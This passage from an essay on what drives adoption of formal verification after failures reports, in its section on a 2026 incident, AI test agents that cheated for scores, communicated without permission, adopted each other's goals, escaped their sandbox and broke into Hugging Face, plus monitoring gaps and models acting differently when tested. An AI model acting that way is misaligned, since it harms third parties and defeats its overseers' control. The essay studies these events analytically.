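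In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper marked as work in progress, Birkland (2019) called his original theory "at best incomplete". He now thinks that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but doesn't guarantee change. It needs what Kingdon called an accompaniment, which includes ideas that people already hold. After the September 11 attacks, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, well before the official inquiry reported in 2004. Many of the act's provisions had been on political wish lists for years.

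The verification cases fit this revised theory better. Before the Pentium, Ariane and DAO failures, researchers or engineers were already working on the methods that later spread. After the Therac-25 accidents, the familiar remedies were interlocks and better documentation.

In Birkland's account of school shootings, journalists and politicians blamed guns, video games, parents and much else. Congress could not easily restrict entertainment and had little control over schools, so it passed tougher penalties and funded school security. The Food and Drug Administration may likewise have demanded what its existing powers and expertise allowed it to judge. Few of its staff could have assessed a formal proof in 1986.

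DeLeo and colleagues add that single events rarely lead to policy change, which more often follows accumulated experience. Smart contracts fit this pattern, since new thefts kept drawing attention to the problem, but Intel, which had one recall, does not. They also warn that a new law is not evidence of learning, since many laws only send more money to existing programmes. For the same reason, a company's announcement after a failure is weak evidence of lasting investment.

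Birkland originally looked for effects within two years of an event, a period too short to capture the Pentium 4's 10,000 proofs or the growth of PolySpace. DeLeo and colleagues used 25 years of data because, they note, policy changes often take a decade or more to appear. A larger problem with using the theory as a guide to future failures is that, according to Birkland, nobody can know how much an event focused attention until its effects have appeared.

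### Why there were so few disasters to learn from

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who wrote *Mechanizing Proof*, a history of computer proof, gave a different reason for the slow spread of formal verification. He described a "Hoare Paradox", which Haigh summarises in *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods*: programmers had mostly failed to turn their work into a rigorous engineering discipline, yet their software worked tolerably well, and computer control had not killed large numbers of people. If MacKenzie was right, most companies never had a failure that made testing look inadequate.

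MacKenzie also examined whether a proof is purely an exercise in logic or partly a way for people to reach agreement, and he let both sides state their case, according to Brian Hayes's review of the book in American Scientist (2002). The Rockwell Collins certification shows why agreement matters in practice. The company's proof was about a mathematical model of its processor, so government reviewers compared the model with the actual chip line by line, then reran the proof on their own trusted copy of the theorem prover. A company with no reviewers to convince gets less benefit from the same proof.

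### What practitioners say holds them back

In 2013, the *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* reported interviews with 31 people at nine organisations in American aerospace, including Boeing, Honeywell, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration. Lack of education was the most common type of barrier, with 27 responses, followed by problems with tools, with 20, while cost had only six. Seven people said that decision makers did not see the advantage of formal methods over testing.

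When the interviewers asked for remedies, four people suggested requiring formal methods in new contracts, and only one suggested publicising products that had shipped with defects formal methods could have caught. The survey covered people known to have an interest in formal methods or experience of them, so it probably missed many who had rejected them. Even these supporters rarely suggested using failures as an argument, so failures probably played a small part in their own organisations' decisions. The survey concluded that a decision at the top to use formal methods could overcome most of the barriers.

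*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018), by Gleirscher and Marmsoler, is an online survey of 216 practitioners and researchers from Europe and North America. The respondents intended to use formal methods more in future but found them difficult, and named skills, education and the size of real systems among the main obstacles. As with the railway questionnaires, people who already cared about the subject were more likely to reply.

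Even the word "formal" can put people off. Haigh remembers his teacher Cliff Jones, who created the VDM specification method, saying that his publisher had warned him that using the word in a book title would halve sales. Amazon's engineers avoided it for a similar reason. All these obstacles remain after an accident, although the accident may persuade a manager to pay for the training.

### How one changed score alters the result

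Five of the eight cases began with a failure. The failures of the Pentium, Ariane 5 and The DAO led to lasting investment in formal verification, while the Therac-25 did not and CrowdStrike has not so far. Of these five products, only the Pentium and The DAO could not be repaired, so Ariane 5 is the one exception to the pattern that lasting investment follows when the failed product cannot be repaired.

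The scores for Ariane 5 and the DAO are debatable. If "unrepairable" includes products that nobody can correct while they are in use, as with Ariane 5's software during the flight, all three successes had unrepairable products and neither of the other two cases did. But if Ariane 5 keeps its original score and the reversal of the DAO theft by Ethereum's users counts as a repair, only one of the three successes had an unrepairable product. A reader could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the two scores they changed.

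A perfect match would also be weak evidence. A feature assigned at random to three of the five failures would match the three successes one time in ten. Seven independent features of this kind, as many as the table has, would produce at least one perfect match about 52% of the time. The real features are neither random nor independent, but the calculation shows how easily a convincing pattern can appear in so few cases.

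The choice of cases is another problem. Bernardi and colleagues list sixteen costly incidents, only three of which are in the table. One of the others is the failure at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $460 million, almost as much as Intel's charge, after someone failed to update one of its servers. If researchers found that firms like this rarely adopted formal verification, the argument that adoption depends on who pays for a failure would be considerably weaker.

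Two patterns remain reasonable hypotheses. An organisation may adopt formal verification if an authority can refuse permission until it shows that its software is safe, as at Darlington and in Paris. It may also do so if it expects to pay for the next failure, cannot cheaply undo the damage, and already has access to verification specialists. Intel and Ethereum's developers fit the second pattern. Amazon fits it partly, since it feared losing data it could not recover but had no specialists at the start. Ariane 5 fits neither pattern well, because the lasting result was a tool that another company sold, and there is little evidence of how long the rocket's builders used it.

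CrowdStrike is a fairer test of both hypotheses than any of the older cases, because its outcome is still unknown. It can repair its software quickly, its customers bore most of the loss, and no regulator has to approve its updates. Both hypotheses therefore predict that it will not have made a lasting investment in formal verification by 2034, and they will need revising if it has.

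## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the response to them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as code execution or web access. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). As with CrowdStrike's update two years earlier, people soon knew which company was responsible, and it responded with measures other than formal verification.

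### From break-in to attribution

The agents were taking a test of how well they could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards to measure the most they could do, and had meant to keep them off the internet. It concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for the test's answers. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, and the activity inside its systems lasted about two and a half days.

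Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with this test or a similar one, and no other customer content. OpenAI reported that they also obtained a limited amount of private data and some of the company's credentials, and that some agents copied private test material into a public dataset. In a 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used accounts on four other online services. They gained control of a group of computers that OpenAI used for research, but OpenAI said the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited.

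Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company had already reported the attack to the police. On 19 July a security alert warned OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems. OpenAI linked this activity to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. A week passed between the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face and the discovery of who was running them, whereas the Therac-25's manufacturer took ten months to find the first of its two faults.

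OpenAI had seen earlier signs, though. In late May one of its teams noticed agents accessing the internet and leaving messages for one another, neither of which the company allowed. On 5 July its security staff began repairing an internal service that the agents had overloaded, but the people in charge of the repair did not realise what the agents had been doing, and testing resumed. The discovery came on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first signs.

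### What it cost, and who paid

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". Eight days later the company again mentioned significant cost. It gave no total either time, and because regulators are investigating it, it has a reason to emphasise how much it has given up.

The best figure comes from a talk by two OpenAI employees at a security conference in early August. They said the company had spent 3 million GPU hours on the investigation (GPUs are the chips that run AI models) and searched more than 7 billion log entries. Three infrastructure experts told Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, that this much computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the type of chip. Even the higher estimate is about 3% of Intel's $475 million charge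 for the Pentium.

The estimate leaves out staff time, the delayed research and everything OpenAI spent after the talk. But Forlini points out that OpenAI may have taken the computing time from its existing research budget, in which case it spent little extra money.

The new safeguards may eventually cost more than the investigation. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, and this expense recurs with every test. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks, and as of 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Such delays matter to a company competing to release the most capable model, but OpenAI did not estimate their cost.

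Hugging Face had to contain and investigate the attack. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. The $100 million is the amount he requested, so it is a poor guide to the damage.

OpenAI therefore bore much of the measurable cost itself, as Intel did and CrowdStrike largely did not. Damage to its reputation may add to that cost. Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the incident to affect its share price when it goes public. Most of Intel's loss came from the public reaction to its early refusals, so public reaction could also cost OpenAI far more than the investigation did.

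### One company, many causes

OpenAI named four behaviours that contributed to the attack. The agents cheated to get higher scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved correctly, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

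OpenAI's automated monitoring also did not cover the test, and staff did not pass on early warning signs effectively. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in software from other companies, including Hugging Face. The Pentium bug was caused by five wrong entries in a table, but fixing any one of OpenAI's problems would not have fixed the others.

One missing safeguard, monitoring of the agents, might still have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI said that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke in. This makes the monitoring look better than it should, because OpenAI had improved it after the incident to detect this kind of behaviour. But Delangue also thought that constantly monitoring agents' logs was basic practice.

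One company accepted responsibility for this incident, but nobody can attribute it to a single defect, which leaves engineers little to specify. Ariane 5 was almost the reverse, because everyone agreed which line of its code had failed, but several partners shared responsibility for leaving that line unprotected.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. His account resembles Leveson's explanation of the Therac-25 accidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

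### Patching code and retraining a model

OpenAI revoked stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected service and reported the flaws in the third-party software to its maker. Engineers can fix such flaws and, in principle, prove that the fixes work. Nobody can recover data that an agent has already copied, but the amount copied seems to have been small.

The model was harder to repair. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had driven most of the attack, and restricted access to it. It could do this because it had never released the model. If a company published a similar model for anyone to download, it could not recall the copies, and the model would be unrepairable in much the same way as the Pentium. OpenAI expects models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

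OpenAI has to retrain its models to change how later ones behave, because a programmer cannot correct a model by rewriting a single line, as was possible with the midpoint formula. A model's behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, which OpenAI adjusts by giving the model tasks and scoring the results. OpenAI is adding scores that reward an agent for recognising a broken task or stopping safely, and is training agents to ignore unauthorised instructions from other agents.

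The evidence on whether this has worked is statistical. When OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get, the model compromised infrastructure less often, and the largest reduction was more than a hundredfold. If 2% of runs had ended in such an attack before, a hundredfold reduction would still leave two in every 10,000. That is a large improvement, but not the kind of guarantee a proof gives.

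OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its December post *How we measure alignment*. It writes that it cannot put a model in every possible situation, so it relies on "proxies", meaning tests and observations in narrower settings. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In one study, OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so such tests can help to rank models, but they are less reliable for predicting how often a particular model will misbehave.

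thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models performed similarly to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This is weak evidence that retraining has failed, because GPT-6 Astra was itself still unreleased in August and may already have had some of the new training. But it is no evidence of continued improvement either.

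California alleges that on 20 September, despite the stronger isolation, an agent in a training run escaped its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that category, the new procedure did not work as intended. An OpenAI employee had told Booth in July that the company always tries to patch such escapes but cannot patch everything a creative AI can do.

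### Other agents, other companies

Within a few weeks that summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported agents operating beyond their intended limits, according to NVIDIA. Forlini reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did its own investigation after the Hugging Face attack and found three unrelated examples of its AI doing the same thing. She does not say what those cases cost, who was to blame or how Anthropic responded.

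California's complaint against OpenAI also cites alleged incidents involving Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, which distributes software. IBTimes UK does not report what any of these incidents cost, what caused them or how they were fixed, and no court has tested the allegations. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly reported only 27. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

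### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI described most of its changes in its two August posts. In September it added a voluntary reporting scheme, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

| Type of response | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Training pauses | Stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release; held back its largest planned run |
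| Isolation | Tightened the separation of workloads that run untrusted code; restricted internet access; removed vulnerable shared services |
| Monitoring | Required it for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Alignment training | Rewarded agents for stopping safely; trained them to stay within their task and permissions |
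| Incident response | Set clearer rules for who must respond and who can stop a run |
| Outside investigation | Took advice from CrowdStrike; worked with the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which published their own report |
| Disclosure | Published a technical report in August and six more reports of concerning behaviour in September |

The monitoring works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. The system can report only behaviour that one of its stages detects, so it resembles testing more than proof.

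Anthropic also paused some of its training, as Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) noted.

The attack was only one of OpenAI's reasons for these changes. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), although the attack had made them more urgent. Its other stated reason was early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents before July, so the attack mostly led it to expand existing work, as the Pentium bug led Intel to expand its use of formal verification.

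### Lawmakers and attorneys general

No American law required OpenAI to disclose the attack. Booth explains that California and New York require AI companies to report only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others then weakened it.

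On 23 July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the attack as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if ordered to by the Secretary of Homeland Security. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The attack therefore helped promote an idea that already existed, as Birkland's revised theory would predict. The bill's reporting rules would exclude incidents during structured testing, so they might not have covered this one.

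State attorneys general went further. In August the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced that it had joined a coalition seeking answers from OpenAI (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). City & State PA (2026) reported that the coalition had 15 states. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to a commentary in SC Media by Ziv Karliner, who runs a company that sells security for AI agents.

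California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers the community (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of incidents (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem.

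The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, but it might count many more violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state considers risky, which could cost far more.

None of these authorities could have refused permission for the test. Booth noted in July that no law governed the security of AI models that companies use only internally. The attorneys general are therefore more like the Therac-25's regulators than the regulator at Darlington. According to Engadget, the lawsuit would make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its testing environments. OpenAI says it is already doing both.

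### Formal checks on what an agent may do

Neither of OpenAI's August posts mentions formal verification. In November, OpenAI summarised its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* as model alignment, sandboxing (running models in isolated environments), blocking safeguards and monitoring. In October, Anthropic promoted AI-written proofs of ordinary software in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The reason it gave was that AI can easily find and exploit bugs, not the behaviour of its own agents.

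The chipmaker Nvidia does offer formal verification for agents. Its OpenShell software runs agents in isolated environments and enforces rules about which files and networks they can use. Nvidia's *OpenShell* page describes a component called Policy Prover, which checks whether the permissions in those rules stay within limits the operator has set. It either proves that they do or identifies an action that would exceed them.

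For example, suppose an operator decides that an agent may write files only in a folder called "reports", but the detailed rules allow it to write in any folder whose name begins with "rep". A prover can turn both statements into logical formulas and use a solver to look for an action that the rules allow and the boundary forbids. The solver might find that the agent could write to "replies". If someone corrects the rule to name only "reports", no such action exists for any folder name. This is formal verification of the agent's permissions, not of the AI model, and the operator's boundary is the specification.

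The developer zredlined (2026), in *feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)*, proposed the tool on 31 March, more than three months before the attack, so the attack did not prompt this work. The first version was meant to check whether a set of rules allowed data to leave the isolated environment, and whether it allowed an agent to write where the operator had intended it only to read. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, lists as previous work the proofs that Amazon uses to check access rules in its cloud. The attack may have given Nvidia a better argument for the tool, much as The DAO gave one to the makers of Oyente.

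Google added a similar checker in August for CEL, a small language that programmers use to write conditions such as access rules. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents it as protection for agent systems in general. The checker searches only to a depth that the user sets, as Kani does with loops. If a possible problem depends on a function it cannot interpret, the checker marks the result inconclusive instead of raising an alarm.

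These tools verify a model of the rules. They do not prove that the software enforcing the rules is free of flaws, and flaws in other companies' software were among the causes of the July attack. A proof about permissions also does not rule out harm within them, since an agent allowed to send email can send a harmful one.

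## AI-written proofs in 2026 and what prompted them

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published machine-checked proofs about widely used software. Their AI models produced the proofs, which would once have taken experts years to write. Both published within four months of the break-in at Hugging Face, but others had begun similar work before the break-in, and both companies gave a broader fear of cyberattacks as their reason.

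### Tests that became specifications

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team worked with Theorem, a company that develops AI for program verification. They chose 123 software libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

Each fuzz test is a short program that passes generated data to a library function to see whether it crashes. Claude rewrote such tests as theorems stating that no input meeting certain conditions can cause a crash. The proofs cover 239 of these entry points, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report. Rocq, a proof checker like Lean, checked them. Because the tests already existed, the team did not have to write every specification from scratch.

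Suppose a decompression program counts the bytes of free space it has left. The count is 3, and an instruction in the compressed file calls for 5 more bytes to be written. The count should fall to −2, but an unsigned 32-bit number cannot be negative, so it wraps round to 4,294,967,294. The program then continues as if it had four gigabytes of space and writes over other data. A fuzzer reveals this only if it generates a file with such an instruction at the right point. Anyone trying to prove that the program cannot crash has to show that the count is never smaller than the number subtracted from it, and cannot do so for that subtraction.

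Claude found an error of this kind, in which a counter could go below zero and cause out-of-bounds writes during decompression. Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers usually try small inputs because they can run more of them, which may be why nobody had noticed this one. Claude also found a flaw in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. RBC-Ukraine puts the total in the hundreds and says Claude repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected software.

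Claude's proofs, like those for Ethereum's deposit contract, are about the compiled code, so they do not depend on the compiler. But the code was compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few phones or desktop computers use. A compiler produces different instructions for an Intel or Arm chip, so the proofs are only indirect evidence about the versions most people run. The proofs also use a model of Linux and cover only programs that do one thing at a time, which excludes race conditions like those in the Therac-25 and DynamoDB. Anthropic acknowledges that the software can still have bugs outside the stated properties and assumptions. For example, an image decoder that never crashes can still produce the wrong picture.

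### What DeepMind proved about Signal

The Signal protocol encrypts messages in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the compiled Arm code of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. The aim was to prove that the software protects messages, a much stronger claim than that it does not crash.

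For example, Signal calculates each message's key from earlier key material, using a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. A thief who copies that material after the tenth message can work out the next few keys, but not the key to the ninth. This property is called forward secrecy. The two devices also regularly agree on a new secret and mix it into their keys, which shuts the thief out again if the thief no longer has access to either device. This is called post-compromise security. The proofs cover both properties, along with authentication and the secrecy of the first exchange between two people.

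The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's (2026) announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million", so the count may depend on what it includes. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* divides the larger total into 1.2 million lines of reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million about the processor's instructions. This division resembles refinement in the B method, with the smaller part proving that the design keeps messages secret and the larger part proving that the compiled program follows the design.

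Nobody needs to read most of this, because Lean checks it. People must still trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. At ten seconds a line, one person could read those in about 72 hours, while the full proof would take nine years of working days. Careful reviewers would need much longer for difficult definitions, but the trusted part is still short enough for people to check.

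DeepMind also tested the method on two real bugs that Signal had fixed long ago. The researchers put the bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). A proof of insecurity is more informative than a failed attempt to prove security, which might just mean that the agents gave up too soon. But the test covered only two bugs, and the researchers knew about both beforehand. Schneier (2026) noted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* that the agents found no new vulnerabilities in the current code.

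DeepMind verified only a small test program for one-to-one conversations, not the whole of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). Libnanews adds that the proofs assume each low-level cryptographic component meets a stated contract. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because nobody has proved that the functions cryptographers rely on are hard to reverse. The proof also would not reveal whether someone had added code to the Signal app that copies messages before encryption.

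### How much cheaper proof has become

Formal verification used to be limited to a few exceptional products because it took so much work. Intel spent about twenty person-years on the Core i7's execution cluster. Tom's Hardware gives twenty years for seL4, a small operating-system core, and six for CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language. Both figures are probably person-years. Few companies could justify that much work unless they expected a mistake to be ruinous.

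The clearest comparison of work with and without AI comes from Theorem, which announced in February that AI had translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook on program proof from Rocq into Lean, with a proof that each translation was faithful. The project took about two person-days of human work. Theorem estimated that people working without AI would have needed 2.75 person-years, about 350 times as long. But Theorem wants to sell verification, and its comparison counts only human time, not the price of the computing. A textbook is also much tidier than industrial code.

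Anthropic announced the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result in number theory. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years. Claude finished it in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean and using about six billion output tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the output alone would cost $150,000. That is expensive for one theorem, but far less than paying a team of specialists for several years.

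Smaller budgets can also be enough. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports that he directed AI agents in his spare time, using consumer subscriptions, and that in five weeks they produced a verified compiler, a small system for running several programs at once, and a chip design that he submitted for manufacture. He argues that, because of AI, proof now saves more time than it takes. Someone who directs many agents cannot read everything they write, so they need an automatic check that rejects bad arguments, however persuasive. But Hickey is a formal methods specialist and does not claim that other people could repeat his results. His chip was also only partly verified. In the version he analysed in detail, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from proved designs, and agents wrote the rest as ordinary circuit descriptions.

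DeepMind's project took four weeks, but the company has not disclosed what it cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. The Signal Foundation had already verified some parts of its code, which DeepMind's researchers acknowledged sped up their work. An unprepared project would therefore need more effort. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, told Wired that the method had "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software, as The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* reported.

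### Threat, price or incident

Anthropic and DeepMind both stated their reasons when they published. Anthropic first argued that the standard defences are no longer sufficient because AI can find and exploit bugs. As evidence, it linked to Mozilla's May account of hardening the Firefox browser and to its own tests of how well AI can write exploits. It then said that proof had been impractical for most projects because it needed years of expert effort. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue similarly that finding and fixing bugs one by one has inherent limits, even with AI's help, and that formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. Neither opening argument depends on the July break-in.

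The dates are also evidence against the break-in being the cause. *Anthropic’s newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 6 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found over 500 previously unknown flaws. The claim came from the Frontier Red Team, which published the proofs in October. By the end of May, Nicholas Carlini, who helped write the October post, had demonstrated the same ability at a security conference. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* cited his demonstration as a reason to adopt formal methods, which the company sells.

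AI was also already writing proofs about software by then. Theorem had raised $6 million by April, and one of its staff told VentureBeat that AI now wrote all of its proofs. By mid-June, SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* had described a planned programme to prove critical software correct, including the systems on which companies train and run AI models. RAND, an American research institute, published a study on verifying machine-learning infrastructure in the same month, before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

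Software had dangerous bugs long before 2026, and criminals exploited them, yet most companies did not pay for proofs. In 2026, AI made attacks easier and proofs cheaper at about the same time. The lower price best explains why this work appeared when it did, because 180 million lines of proof would have been impossible at the old rates, however great the danger. The threat of attack better explains the choice of targets, since both companies selected software that an attacker would want to break when they could have proved something easier.

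Both companies also had a commercial reason, since they sell the models that wrote the proofs. A machine-checked proof is a convincing advertisement because customers don't have to take the company's word for it. The companies had also been training models to prove mathematical theorems, and software was an obvious next use for them. This motive would exist without any threat from hackers, and it fits equally well with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has no security use.

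The break-in may still have made the work more urgent or easier to get approved, since it was a public example of AI exploiting unknown flaws and the proofs came after it. But its influence would be smaller than that of the division bug at Intel. A flaw that no attacker exploited may have had a similar influence at Axiom, a blockchain company. Axiom introduced its own verification work by citing a flaw in Orchard, the part of the cryptocurrency Zcash that handles private payments. The flaw had survived four years of testing and audits until a researcher found it with the help of an Anthropic model.

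### Somebody still has to say what to prove

DeepMind's researchers wrote that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", according to Tom's Hardware. They spent most of their effort on specifications, and experts reviewed each one. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the same point about a less careful use of AI. An Anthropic manager asked a model to formalise the company's toolkit for building agents, and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such an exercise does not establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells the expertise they think is still necessary.

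Anthropic researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 old bugs by trying to write an informal proof that the code was correct. In each bug, the software broke one of its own rules, often without crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the model found 8 of the 21 when it had to work out the rules itself, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. The proofs were not machine-checked, and later tests suggested that some newer models had memorized many of the older bugs during training. But the model was the same in both conditions, so the difference probably came from knowing the rule.

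Engineers can sometimes avoid writing the specification themselves. Anthropic's team took it from existing tests. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that Theorem built to generate the specification for its textbook translation from the original source code. This works because a correct translation must mean the same as the original. Both shortcuts can miss errors, because a fuzz test usually detects only crashes and a faithful translation keeps any mistake in the original.

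Mistakes in a formal statement can be hard to see. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. The Lean version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. A true statement that is weaker than people think is more dangerous than a false one, because it can have a valid proof. Of 290 recent mathematical results for which OpenAI supplied Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 in which the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

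### The flaw in Lean's proof checker

Lean itself was a source of doubt in 2026. The flaw its developers fixed in July was a soundness bug, meaning it could let a false theorem through. It was in the kernel, the small program that makes the final decision on every proof. Xena links to a post-mortem dated 1 August. If a checker accepts a single contradiction, such as 0 = 1, a user can then "prove" that any program is secure. An impossible assumption in Kani has much the same effect.

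In ordinary use, a mathematician would probably notice such an absurd result. An AI agent trying to finish a proof might exploit the flaw, and nobody reads millions of lines to check. Lean's approval still has value, because other people have written separate kernels for Lean and a user can run the same proof through several of them. Lean (2026) said in a June presentation that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The danger for Signal's proof is probably small, since DeepMind published it more than three months after the fix. Anthropic's proofs of the 123 libraries use Rocq, so a flaw in Lean would not affect them.

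### Ordinary code and the behaviour of a model

All these proofs concern conventional software, in which each instruction has an exact meaning and an engineer can say what the result should be. They do not show how an AI model will behave. The work closest to the models themselves is FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic published in November with three outside partners. For each reply, it produces cryptographic evidence that a particular model generated it. Someone who has tested a model for safety could use this evidence to confirm that the company is serving customers the same model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the extra computing at about 72 times the normal amount. The team used Lean to prove that the method is sound, but the check does not assess whether a reply is harmful.

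The essay *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues for more spending on formal methods because they can reduce some of the short-term danger from AI-assisted hacking. It explicitly does not claim that they solve AI safety in general. Verified software would leave an agent with fewer flaws to exploit, but it would not change what the agent tries to do.

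## Whether an AI failure would lead to investment in proof

An AI system can fail because of a bug in the software around the model, because an agent exceeds its permissions, or because the model produces harmful output or makes a bad judgement. The break-in at Hugging Face involved all three. A failure can lead to investment in proof only if someone can say what to prove, which is much easier for some AI failures than for others.

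### What a proof could cover

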